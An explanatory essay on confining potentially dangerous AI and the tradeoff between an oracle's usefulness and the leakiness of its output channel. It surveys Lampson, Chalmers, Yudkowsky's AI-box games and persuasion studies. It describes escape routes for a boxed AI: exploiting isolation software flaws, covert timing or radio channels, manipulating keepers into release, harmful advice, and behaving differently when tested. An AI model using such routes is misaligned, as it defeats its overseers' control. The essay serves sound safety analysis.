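# The tradeoff between the usefulness of a confined AI and the leakiness of its output channel

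## Confining an AI and asking it questions: the background

AI confinement is a proposal to run a potentially dangerous AI on a computer cut off from the rest of the world and let it communicate with people only through a narrow, supervised channel. Writers have discussed the idea mostly in connection with superintelligence, a system far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task, including understanding people. The debate began in the mid-1980s and was most active between 2000 and 2014. No superintelligence existed to study then, so participants argued from computer security, philosophy, thought experiments and a few role-played conversations.

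People want to confine such a machine because nobody knows how to give it good goals. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) uses the order "make all people happy" as an example. Any human who hears it thinks of health, money, love and entertainment. A machine that followed the literal wording could kill everyone, since nobody would then be unhappy, or surgically fix a smile on every face, and it would pick whichever method needed the fewest resources. The example is a caricature, because a system that understood people well would know that nobody meant that. The worry is that knowing what people meant does not by itself give a machine any reason to act on it.

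A slightly wrong goal would matter less if people could correct it afterwards. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, adopt the common view that people might not get the chance. On this view, an advanced AI with almost any goal will also seek to preserve itself, improve itself and acquire resources, because these help it achieve that goal. It therefore has a motive to deceive the people who test it. Babcock et al. add that experience with software gives little hope that developers will get the goals right on the first try.

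Confining an AI was meant to give researchers time to study it before deciding whether to release it, and to let them ask it questions in the meantime. The idea of asking such a machine for help goes back at least to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the passage and describes the confinement proposal as Good's machine "with a dose of caution". Some later advocates hoped to ask a confined AI directly how to control such machines, and have it help design an unconfined AI that would be safe.

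### The parts of the arrangement

A confined AI, or boxed AI, runs on isolated hardware or software, and its only authorised contact with the world is through a restricted channel. Some writers prefer the term "containment"; Babcock and colleagues treat "confinement", "boxing" and "containment" as synonyms. The output channel is the authorised route by which the AI's answers reach people. The keepers are the people who read the output and can release the AI or act on its advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, used the word "gatekeeper" for this role in 2002.

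An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Confinement is a restraint that someone places on a program from outside, whatever the program's job. Most proposals combine the two, but a researcher could confine an AI and only watch it, without asking it anything, and an engineer could in principle build an oracle and leave it on an open network. Oracles also vary in scope. Yampolskiy describes a range from a machine that can answer any question to one that replies only "yes", "no" or "unknown" within a single field.

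Those two extremes differ partly in how many bits they carry. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities a message can distinguish. Ten bits can pick out one item from 1,024, and twenty bits can pick out one from just over a million. A yes-or-no answer therefore carries at most one bit, and adding "unknown" as a third option raises the maximum to about 1.6, while an essay carries thousands.

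Bits measure how much information gets through the channel, but not how it affects the reader, so we need two more terms. An information leak is any information that passes from the confined AI to the outside, wanted or not. A correct answer to a keeper's question is therefore a welcome leak. Influence is a change in what the keepers believe or do that the AI caused by choosing its output. A small leak can have more influence than a large one. For example, a single "yes" may lead the keepers to build something, while a long table of accurate figures may not change what they believe or do.

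### From Drexler to Bostrom

The main contributions came from a small number of people, several of whom were answering one another.

- 1986: K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, suggests confining superhuman machines so that people can examine and use their results safely.
- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, replies that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".
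- 2002: Yudkowsky argues that a smarter-than-human AI would talk its keeper into releasing it, and starts to act out the argument in private chats with volunteers.
- 2010: The philosopher David Chalmers considers testing AIs inside a sealed virtual world and concludes that a truly leakproof one would be impossible, or at least pointless.
- 2012: Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, all at Oxford, publish *Thinking Inside the Box*, on how people might control and use an oracle.
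- 2012: Yampolskiy recasts the matter as a problem in computer security and grades the levels of communication that keepers might allow.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sets boxes and oracles among many other methods of control and brings the subject to a general readership.

The exchange between Drexler and Vinge already contains much of the later argument. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in at home with only a thin data link to some masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. One hour for the masters would be about 114 years for the prisoner. Vinge says that in that time the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. This is the mild case, because the prisoner's mind is of human quality and only runs faster. Vinge thought a mind of higher quality would be different and much stranger.

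Vinge's image of the prisoner is persuasive, but it assumes that the prisoner has enough information to reason from. A prisoner who knew nothing about his masters might spend his 114 years on bad guesses. Vinge gives his prisoner a little data but doesn't say how much would be enough.

Vinge also objected to restraining the machine by building rules into its mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a device clearly less able than its unrestrained rivals, and that human competition would then favour the rivals. He was writing about internal rules, but the same objection applies to restricting an output channel, because the restraint that makes the machine safe also makes it less useful.

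In 2012 Yampolskiy reported a general consensus among researchers that nobody could sustain such confinement successfully. Five years later Babcock and colleagues, including Yampolskiy, were a little more hopeful about the human side of the problem. They saw work on limiting an AI's communication as encouraging progress, but agreed that containment is not a long-term solution and is most useful for testing machines that will have to be made safe by other means.

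### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists worried about confining programs long before anyone proposed confining a superintelligence. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that someone else owns. The service has to work on the data without passing any of it to the program's owner. Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are files and other memory that the service can write and an outsider can read, at once or later. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service has to produce as part of its normal work, such as the bill. The owner must get a copy of the bill, and a dishonest service could encode some of the customer's data in the amount. Even a bill of tightly restricted form might carry "a few bits or tens of bits". Covert channels are effects that nobody intended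 to carry information. For instance, a service can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and a second program on the same machine can read the message from the changes in speed.

Complete isolation would stop all of this, but Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical". For the legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, which means letting the customer determine everything that goes into them. A bill can be masked the way firms already buy things. The vendor publishes its rates, the customer works out the sum, and the vendor accepts or refuses the order. Because the service doesn't choose the figure, it can't hide anything in it. Where masking the covert channels would be too burdensome, Lampson suggested limiting how much they can carry. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) points out that a small leak need not mean a small harm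 when the sender can choose which fact to leak.

The same classification of channels applies to a superintelligence, but masking runs into trouble with the content of its answers. A customer can work out his own bill, but keepers who could work out an oracle's answer would not need the oracle. They can still dictate the answer's form, length and timing, which is what several later proposals consist of, but the content has to come from the machine. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the security researcher Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that system designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, and that most of the loss would come from closing the covert ones. With an oracle, closing the legitimate channel sacrifices the most usefulness, because that channel carries the answers.

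The two cases also differ in who needs protecting. Lampson's customer fears that the service will leak information to a third party. Lampson was less concerned that it might give the customer wrong results. He saw no general technical cure for that short of certifying the program, but the customer would at least have the results as evidence for a claim. He wrote about leaks instead because they usually leave no sign. The keepers of a superintelligence are in the customer's position, but for them bad answers are the larger danger. They are the people a bad answer would harm, and if it is cleverly manipulative, they may never have any evidence against it.

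Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, brought Lampson's vocabulary into the debate about AI. He defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of keeping an AI in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the confinement authority has authorised the exchange. He sought only a protocol that might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people continued to benefit from it.

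The definition fits an oracle because it includes legitimate channels, but much then depends on what "authorised" means. Suppose a keeper asks for a treatment for some disease and gets a sound one, in wording that also hides a message to somebody else. The confinement has failed because the hidden exchange was not authorised, even though the channel was legitimate. Now suppose the answer openly argues for the AI's release, and the keeper reads it, agrees and unlocks the box. Taken literally, the definition would seem to count this as a success until the moment of release, because every word went through the proper channel to the proper reader. Yampolskiy plainly did not want that result. As Babcock and colleagues note, his analysis of the ways to attack a confinement system includes social engineering, the security term for getting past a safeguard by manipulating the people who run it.

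### Three ways out of a box

The most obvious way for a confined AI to escape is to break its container. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws for the main products that engineers use to isolate programs. Every major product they checked had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years, and the rate of new discoveries suggested that many more would follow. They thought people could probably fix all the flaws that humans can easily find, but saw no reason to expect the repaired software to hold against something smarter. Disconnecting the computer from the internet only partly helps, because the AI can still tamper with the tests, the monitoring software and the hardware.

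The AI could also leak information through covert channels. It might vary the timing of its replies or, in one of the more extreme speculations that Babcock and colleagues mention, use ordinary components as a transmitter by making them give off radio interference. Adding noise does not close such a channel, because, as Lampson observed, a suitable code will get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, however faint the effect, as long as it is not zero. A covert channel does need a receiver who knows how to read it. In Lampson's example, the owner of the service is the receiver. A solitary AI may have nobody outside who is listening, in which case covert signals will do it little good until it has recruited someone, most naturally through its ordinary answers.

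Those authorised answers are also a way out, and the tradeoff between usefulness and leakiness concerns this route. Even if engineers dealt with everything above, so that the software had no flaws and no signal escaped by timing or radio, the keepers would still read what the AI writes, since they built it to get its answers. Vinge's prisoner gets out this way. So does the AI in the short dialogue Yudkowsky used to introduce his tests. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single line to the programmers, and the other replies that "Humans are not secure," so the amount of security on the box makes no difference.

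An AI could also escape without persuading its keeper to release it. The keeper might accept its blueprint for a machine that manufactures things at the molecular scale, build the machine, and unintentionally set the AI loose. Yudkowsky ruled that such a trick would not count as a win in his tests, which were only about persuasion, but he thought it obvious that a real AI could use it. Better locks would not prevent this. The keepers can ask less or accept shorter answers, but either way they give up some of what they hoped to learn.

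## The argument that a leakproof AI would be pointless

The best-known argument that keepers cannot avoid this loss comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who was not writing about oracles. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) asks how people could create machines of human intelligence and above without coming to harm. Robots that shared our physical environment might compete with us for space and energy, and could injure us directly. Chalmers therefore suggests creating the first such machines in virtual worlds simulated on a computer. An AI there could do as it liked in its own world without acting directly on ours, and its makers could watch how it behaved in many settings before deciding whether to trust it.

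He calls the ideal version a "leakproof singularity", where "singularity" means a rapid rise to superintelligence as each generation of machines designs a cleverer one. The makers would write the laws of the simulated world so that nothing anyone did inside it could open a way out. In principle, the whole rise to superintelligence could happen inside that world.

Chalmers writes that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI has to have some effect on us to be useful or even interesting. At the very least, we must be able to observe it, and when we do, information leaks from its world into ours and affects us. People could prevent any leak by running a program on a sealed machine and melting the machine down without ever looking at the results, but then they would have had no reason to run the program.

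Chalmers seems to have been more hopeful about the idea when he presented it in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference in New York. In a blog post the next day, *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, Wood (2009) reports that Chalmers called the simulated world both the most plausible route to superintelligence and the safest. He gave four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no red pills, allow no external input, and go slow. He probably also raised the worry about pointlessness in the talk, since a commenter on Wood's post attributed it to him. In the later paper, Chalmers weakened the ban on external input to "Minimize input" and called the leakproof world an unattainable ideal.

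### The argument in steps

Elsewhere in the paper, Chalmers numbers the premises of his arguments so that anyone who rejects a conclusion can see which premises they must deny. He does not do this for the leakproof argument, but it can be divided into four premises and a conclusion. In this form, it applies to an oracle as much as to the inhabitants of a simulated world.

1. A useful AI must change what people know or do.
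2. Such a change is influence.
3. The people whom the AI influences can release it or carry out its plans.
4. A much smarter system can choose outputs that are useful and also steer the reader.
5. Therefore, a useful channel is a route out.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Even an AI that only checks proofs and reports "valid" changes what people know. A machine that runs a power station can be useful even if nobody reads its output, but it isn't a counterexample because it acts on the world directly and so isn't confined.

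The change doesn't have to be large, however. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to his critics, Chalmers imagines superintelligent beings who run millions of simulated universes overnight, watch none of them, and collect statistics at the end. They would do this because it was useful, and he thinks they might well be able to make it fairly safe, since the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that someone observes. But the statistics are information that has leaked out, so even on Chalmers's own view, a system can leak a little, be useful, and pose little danger.

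Premise 2 is true only to the extent that the question leaves the AI something to choose. An output can change people's minds without being influence, because influence depends on the AI's choice of output. If a keeper asks for the product of two large numbers and gets the right answer, the keeper believes something new, but arithmetic determined the answer. The AI could only choose between a right answer and a wrong one, and the keeper could catch a wrong one with a calculator. If the keeper instead asks for an essay on how to reduce poverty, thousands of essays would answer the question about equally well, and the AI picks one of them. Later writers tried to measure in bits how much choice a question leaves the AI.

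The same is true of watching. Suppose the keepers of a simulated world learn a new way of building bridges by watching its inhabitants build one. The inhabitants have influenced the keepers if they suspected they had an audience and built the bridge to impress it, but not if they only wanted to cross the river, even though the picture on the screen could be identical in both cases.

### An AI with no wish to get out

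Chalmers writes of a superintelligence that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will", so his claim applies only to an AI that wants to escape. An AI with no wish to influence anyone would still affect its readers, but those effects would be undirected and therefore unlikely to produce an outcome as specific as its release.

Earlier in the paper he considers an AI of roughly this kind, which would answer questions or carry out set tasks but have no goals of its own. He grants that it might pose fewer risks, at least with a responsible controller, and that it could be a useful first step. But he doubts it is feasible, and thinks it would be limited even if it were. He also expects the solution to be temporary, because sooner or later someone will build machines with minds more like ours, if only by copying human brains in software. For the rest of the paper he assumes that AI systems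 have goals, though he admits that this may be a sort of anthropomorphism.

These reasons suggest that people will not stick to building AIs without goals, but they don't show that an AI without goals would escape confinement. The leakproof argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that the AI has a goal it could advance by escaping or by steering its keepers. Many writers think almost any goal would do, for the reasons Babcock and colleagues gave. Confinement doesn't settle whether engineers could build an oracle without this motive, because that depends on how they design its goals.

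An AI's owners might also release it even if it never tried to persuade them. Chalmers points out that many of the benefits of advanced AI may lie in giving it access to the internet and to physical machinery. After some years of good answers, the owners could decide to connect it for ordinary commercial reasons. Their safety would then depend on the AI's goals, and they had confined it because they didn't know whether they could rely on those goals.

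### Keepers who bind themselves in advance

In Chalmers's account, people decide whether the AI gets out. Its creators will presumably have some way to connect it to the internet or give it a body, so anything that changes their minds could lead to its release. An obvious response is to take the decision away from them by building the machine with no way to connect it to anything, giving the only key to people who never see the output, or setting the hardware to destroy itself on a fixed date.

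Measures like these would help in the scene Chalmers describes, in which the AI tells its keepers about the diseases it could cure and the people it could save from dying in the coming days and months. Even a fully convinced keeper can't let it out without a key, but he can persuade the people who have one. Anyone with the design can also rebuild the machine without the restrictions.

Keepers who permanently bind themselves to confining an AI also lose the option of releasing it if it turns out to be trustworthy. Yampolskiy held that people should never release a confined AI, even if they had reason to believe it benign. Chalmers hesitates to accept this because he thinks somebody will probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and it would be better if the first one were benign.

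Locking away the key also doesn't prevent harm from advice. Suppose the keepers ask for a vaccine and get one that works but causes harm that appears only ten years later. Nobody has released the AI, and the keepers have used it as they intended. They could rule out such harm by promising never to act on an answer, but the AI would then be as pointless as one that nobody observes. They could instead promise something narrower, such as to act only on answers they have checked. Several later proposals take this approach, which rules out using answers that nobody can check. So premise 3 holds even for an AI that nobody has the power to release, as long as people use its answers.

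### From leaking information to winning release

In his few pages on the subject, Chalmers uses "leak" to cover information passing out of the simulated world, the AI itself getting out, and information about us getting in. He establishes beyond doubt that a useful AI leaks information, but this is nearly true by definition and is no threat by itself. Every prison that allows letters leaks information, yet hardly any prisoners have gained their release by writing them. The important claim is that enough influence gets through to win the AI's release or to have people carry out a harmful plan. This does not follow from the fact that information leaks, so "impossible, or at least pointless" is not proof that confinement fails.

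I don't think the record supports charging Chalmers himself with this mistake.

He treats the AI's escape as a further point, reasoning that a superintelligence could reverse-engineer human psychology and work out which communications would get it access. He defines a superintelligence as at least as far above the cleverest human in intelligence as that human is above a mouse, and he thinks a gap that large would make the task straightforward. This is premise 4, which he defends in a few sentences, with a footnote to Yudkowsky's role-played tests. Much more evidence is needed to establish whether an AI could persuade a keeper to release it through conversation alone.

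The reasoning also has a gap, because even if an AI understood its keepers perfectly, the message most likely to get it released might still be unlikely to work. A perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot beat a careful child, because either player can always force at least a draw. If a keeper accepts only a whole number from 1 to 100, the AI has just a hundred possible messages, and perhaps none of them would persuade anybody to release it. (The number could still do harm as advice, if it is the dose of a drug.) Premise 4 is much more plausible in open conversation, because the AI can try one approach after another and learn from the replies.

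The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that a useful channel is a possible way out of confinement. How well it would work for the AI depends on how much of the output the AI can choose and how well it knows its reader.

### Keeping knowledge of people away from the AI

Chalmers argues that an AI that never talked to us could still get out if it knew enough about our world. A superintelligence with access to human texts could model much of our psychology, then behave inside its simulated world in ways that would lead anyone watching to release it. He concludes that we must also stop information from leaking in. Wood quotes him calling this "the key to controllable singularity" in the 2009 talk. Wood explains that people need to see what happens inside the simulation, but the machines inside must not see how people react, or they could learn to manipulate their observers.

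Shortening a confined AI's answers gives it less room to manipulate its readers. Restricting its input can keep it from learning about people, so that it would have trouble tailoring its manipulation to them even in long answers.

Chalmers expects even this to fail against a superintelligence, because people would design the simulated world and a clever enough inhabitant could draw conclusions from the design. He advises minimizing the world's quirks and any hints that it was designed, but he thinks a superintelligence might well find hints that the makers had missed. In a footnote he imagines an "unintelligent design" movement, in which the inhabitants search their world for signs of their creators' weaknesses. Even without any hints, they might devise escape strategies based only on the possibility that various sorts of designers exist. This last step is the least convincing, because a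 strategy that has to work on every possible designer can't exploit the weaknesses of any particular one.

The worry about hints has some support from ordinary software. A commenter on Wood's post, signing as gwern, pointed out that programs have often detected that they were running inside a simulated computer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading AI models are also starting to show reliable signs of situational awareness, the ability to use information about themselves and their circumstances, which allows them to behave differently in a test than in real use. But these models learned from human writing, which includes plenty about testing AI. Chalmers would have withheld all of it, so their success is weaker evidence about an AI that had never read any.

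An AI is also less useful if it doesn't know that people exist. Its keepers couldn't ask it questions, because a question is itself information from outside, so they would have to wait for it to discover something worth having. Simulating an entire physical world would take an enormous amount of computing, so Chalmers suggests a simpler physics, with the AIs' minds running separately from it, as in many virtual worlds today. But the simpler the physics, the less we could learn about our own world from the AIs' discoveries.

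Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reply in their 2012 paper on oracles that withholding knowledge of people can work for technical questions, but not for social ones, which require that knowledge. An AI could work out whether an alloy will crack without knowing that humans exist, but it could not predict how voters would respond to a tax. This answers the charge of pointlessness well, since an AI could know nothing about people and still be worth consulting. But many questions are partly technical and partly social. A vaccine has to suit the human body, a machine has to suit the factories that will build it, and the instructions for either have to be ones people can follow. The AI can learn something about whoever is asking from each of these requirements.

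### How much can a mind infer from a little data?

Technical data might also reveal more than the keepers expect. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is a thought experiment on this point, in which the ones in the box are humans with an average IQ of 140. One day the stars begin to change in brightness, one star each second, and each change carries one bit, brighter or dimmer. The changes stop after a month and a half, when 4,194,304 bits have arrived. The bits form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell.

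In the ten years before the next grid arrives, scientists narrow the explanations down to two: a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the output of a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by simple rules). The first 128 bits of the new grid are enough to favour the five-dimensional space. By the fifth grid, physicists have laws of motion for a universe they have never visited, and the grid looks almost exactly as they expect.

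Thousands of years later, the frames show tentacled creatures trying to teach the humans the word "rock". The humans conclude that they live in a simulation on the creatures' computers, and that the creatures are not very bright. The humans pretend to be stupid, learn about their makers' psychology, talk them into granting internet access, and trick somebody into mixing chemicals that assemble themselves into tiny machines. From when the creatures begin speaking to them, this takes three days of the creatures' time and half a billion years of human time, a ratio of about sixty billion to one, compared with a million to one for Vinge's prisoner.

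Yudkowsky is answering people who say that a finite amount of data limits what anyone can deduce from it. He agrees, but thinks the limit is far higher than they imagine. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But each grid in the story has over four million bits, so even with many of them redundant, it could rule out a vast number of hypotheses. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely hypothesis.

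The story is a good reason not to assume that an input is safe because it is small, but it is a much weaker objection to withholding knowledge of people. Yudkowsky notes that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. Three frames of a falling apple are evidence about gravity because the fall depends on it, but they are little evidence about whether a keeper is lonely or vain, since creatures with very different minds could live under the same gravity.

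The humans in the story watch the aliens for millennia, rather than working out their psychology from a few frames, and the aliens try to teach them to communicate. Learning the aliens' psychology and gaining internet access takes half an hour of alien time, or about three and a half million years for the humans at the story's rate. The aliens also ignore all of Chalmers's advice about input. And since the story is fiction, the humans' theories succeed because the author decided they would.

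Real learning systems can fall far short of the ideal reasoner. A machine can have ample data about orbits, and predict them very well, without finding the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to predict the paths of planets. Its predictions were almost perfect, but when they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that gravitational forces failed to emerge inside the network even with 20 billion tokens (small units of data), for reasons that remained unclear. The network was about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and a superintelligence would reason far better, so the result doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about what is possible.

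### Removing knowledge from today's models

Chalmers and Yudkowsky imagined minds that start out knowing nothing about their makers, but today's language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) point out in *Introducing talkie* that all modern models have learned from the web, directly or indirectly. To follow Chalmers's advice, developers would have to remove knowledge of people from the training data.

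Even removing everything after a certain date is difficult. Levine and colleagues trained a model called talkie on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They hope such models will show whether a machine can arrive at discoveries made after its data ends. They repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is a practical version of Yudkowsky's apple, with a library instead of a webcam. But later knowledge can enter the data through a misdated document or a modern introduction to an old book. Despite their filter, talkie learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

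Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the effects of keeping a model from learning a whole subject. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A small classifier marked the medical words and phrases in the training text. The researchers then either stopped the model from learning to predict them, or did that and also replaced them with a blank symbol. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When the medical words were replaced with blanks, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. The models did slightly worse in biology, which is closely related to medicine, and no worse in other sciences or in subjects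 outside science.

This is encouraging for the technical oracle that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had in mind, since it suggests that developers can remove a subject with little loss of other knowledge. Knowledge of people would be much harder to remove than knowledge of medicine. Rathi and Radford found a loss only in a closely related subject, but nearly every subject is closely related to human psychology. People write for other people, and their writing shows what they expect readers to believe and want. A filter strict enough to remove all of that might leave little besides measurements, formulas and bare code. Discarding so much text would probably make the model less capable, because *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models with enough computing did best on a full pool of web text, including material that developers normally discard as junk.

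A less strict filter would leave traces that models can learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which was trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from the French phrases scattered through them.

The keepers could also put the knowledge back themselves. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology that could help someone make a weapon out of their models' training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used in training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. An oracle that began with no knowledge of people could likewise learn about them from its keepers' questions, and it would learn a good deal over a long conversation.

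### Imperfect isolation for early systems

Chalmers is about as pessimistic as Vinge about confining a superintelligence, but he does not conclude that isolation is useless. He thinks it has better prospects in the early stages, when machines are at or somewhat above human level. If their makers allow no red pills and avoid communicating with them, he thinks it is reasonable to expect at least an initial period in which people can observe these systems without giving them control over our world. He says this approach is not foolproof but is almost certainly safer than building AI in physical bodies, and that we should certainly take it.

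The machines inside could not improve themselves faster than the host computer allowed, which would give people time to study them. If the systems had undesirable properties, their makers could leave them in isolation. Chalmers thinks that switching off the simulation may be out of the question, since it would be a form of genocide if the inhabitants were conscious, but the makers could slow it down while they worked on other systems. If the systems turned out well, the makers could remove the barriers in stages, allowing limited communication first and only later a connection to physical machinery and access to the systems' own code.

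This plan works better for testing machines than for getting answers from them. In the safest stage, the AI is not yet much cleverer than its keepers, and they don't talk to it at all. Each later stage makes the AI more useful and its isolation less reliable. Good behaviour in a weak system is also limited evidence of how a stronger one will behave, especially if the weak system has guessed that somebody is watching. Chalmers tentatively suggests that the time to decide whether to continue might be when the systems start to design others as intelligent as themselves.

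## Whether conversation alone can move a keeper

An AI that can only talk has to persuade its keeper to release it. The role-played chats that Yudkowsky began in 2002 tested directly whether a keeper could be persuaded, with a human playing the AI. Researchers have since measured how far language models can shift people's opinions, with tens of thousands of participants, but on much milder questions than whether to release a dangerous machine.

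### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky called these chats AI-box experiments. He held that a "transhuman" AI, one smarter than any human, could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. People who favoured confinement repeatedly replied that they couldn't imagine anything even such an AI could say to change their minds, because a keeper can always say no. So he offered to play the AI against anyone who was sure they couldn't be persuaded.

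Yudkowsky described the first two games to a mailing list in July 2002, in *AI-Box Experiments*. Nathan Russell had played the keeper in March and David McFadzean in July. Yudkowsky had promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept the AI in for the whole session, but both let it out. McFadzean took longer to persuade, in a game that Yudkowsky estimated at around four hours, twice the agreed minimum. The AI's player may continue past the minimum for as long as the keeper will listen.

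The players in these two games had agreed beforehand only to secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol after the second game and said he had followed it voluntarily in both. Under this protocol, the players talk in a private chat channel. The person playing the AI may lie and use any argument, but can't offer or threaten anything in the real world beyond the agreed sum. The keeper must stay in the conversation for the minimum time, but he can resist however he likes, including by refusing outright or dropping out of character. Tricking him into typing the words of release doesn't count, because he must decide to let the AI out. He also settles any dispute about the rules.

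Some of the rules favour the AI. The keeper is alone, has full authority to release it, and can't consult real friends or a simulated committee. The AI's player also decides the result of any test the keeper runs. If the keeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can supply one, and it works unless the AI's player says otherwise. If the keeper asks for a week to think, the AI's player can announce that the week has passed.

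Yudkowsky's essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three later games. People had started offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out, so a keeper who gave in had to pay. Yudkowsky checked that the players could afford to lose the money. He won the first game and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. The essay says almost nothing about his method, except that he used no clever trick and "did it the hard way".

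### Five games as evidence

Yampolskiy complained in 2012 that the experiments were unscientific and that Yudkowsky had explicitly designed them to show that confinement is impossible. Yudkowsky had already called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which conceded much of the first criticism.

He had also answered the second charge ten years earlier. When Michael Wiik, a member of the mailing list, called the protocol ridiculous and doubted that it could prove anything, Yudkowsky said the experiment was meant to refute people who thought nothing could convince them. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that strong, so nobody has to estimate how often keepers fail. The contest doesn't even have to be fair, as long as the keeper is free to refuse.

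This is a good reply, and the two defeats show that the game could go either way. But the games support only the modest conclusion that a keeper's confidence is poor evidence that he will hold out, since two people who were sure they would hold out were wrong. The games don't show what proportion of keepers would give way, or how a keeper would do with training or a colleague beside him.

Five games are also far too few to give a useful rate. Even with a random sample of players, three releases in five would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the true rate. These players were all volunteers, and Yudkowsky's reasons for accepting them changed. His policy in 2002 was to play only people who advocated confinement and said they couldn't imagine how an AI would persuade them, because he wanted to refute their claim. The people who later offered him thousands of dollars seemed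 to him merely curious.

The money may explain the AI's later defeats. In the first two games, a keeper who let the AI out gave up a $10 or $20 prize, but in the later ones he lost thousands of dollars of his own. Another person who played the AI, under the name Tuxedage, won one game, then accepted the two highest bidders as opponents and lost to both. One of them had paid $300 to play, with $750 at stake if the AI got out. In these two games and Yudkowsky's last three, all played for substantial sums, the keeper held out four times out of five.

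A cash penalty gives a player a reason to refuse even when the AI has convinced him that release would be right. A real keeper who had been convinced would have no such reason, and he would be thinking about real patients whom the AI might cure. Having much more than money at stake would therefore not necessarily make it easier for him to refuse. A player in a $10 game, however, can release an imaginary AI without fear. The cheap games probably made release too easy and the expensive ones too hard, and nobody can say by how much.

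Hal Finney, another member of the mailing list, wondered at the time what the keepers had imagined would happen if they gave in, and why they had wanted to keep the AI confined at all. He suggested that other people question each keeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how committed the keeper was. Yudkowsky found this very interesting and said he would suggest it next time.

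Public questioning would have made up for some of what the secrecy hides. Under the protocol, the players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more. Yudkowsky explained that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them, and would talk themselves into believing they were safe. He was probably right about readers, since words that moved a keeper after four hours of conversation may seem weak to someone skimming them later. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how seriously the keepers took their role, and whether a machine in a box could use whatever worked for a fellow member of their mailing list.

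Yudkowsky played the AI himself, and a superintelligence should be able to persuade at least as well as a human, so his losses are weak evidence that a real one would fail. His wins are also imperfect evidence that it would succeed, because he had two advantages that a confined AI might lack. He had lived among people all his life, and he could simply declare that his cures worked. The keepers of a real AI could test a cure before believing in it, and they might have kept the AI from learning much about people.

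Even a low success rate would be a serious security problem, because a confined AI may get many attempts. If each conversation independently had a 1% chance of leading to release, the AI would have a 63% chance of getting out within a hundred conversations. If Yudkowsky's record applies to real keepers at all, it is alarming even with the two defeats.

### How far language models shift opinions

Experiments with language models have large samples, random assignment and comparison groups, which the AI-box games lacked. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports experiments in which 19 models talked to 76,977 adults in the UK. The models tried to persuade each participant to take a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to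 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points relative to the control group, and xAI's Grok-3 shifted it by 9.1. When the researchers contacted participants again a month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

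The study also compared conversation with a single 200-word message. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, so one message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. On these figures, keepers who forbid any back-and-forth would still leave most of an AI's influence in place.

Using participants' views and personal details made little difference, adding about 0.4 points on average across the several methods tried. Other results are mixed. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 was more persuasive on political topics when it had such details, but reports no significant benefit in its own experiment. These experiments don't test Chalmers's advice to keep an AI ignorant of people, because they varied only what the models knew about one person.

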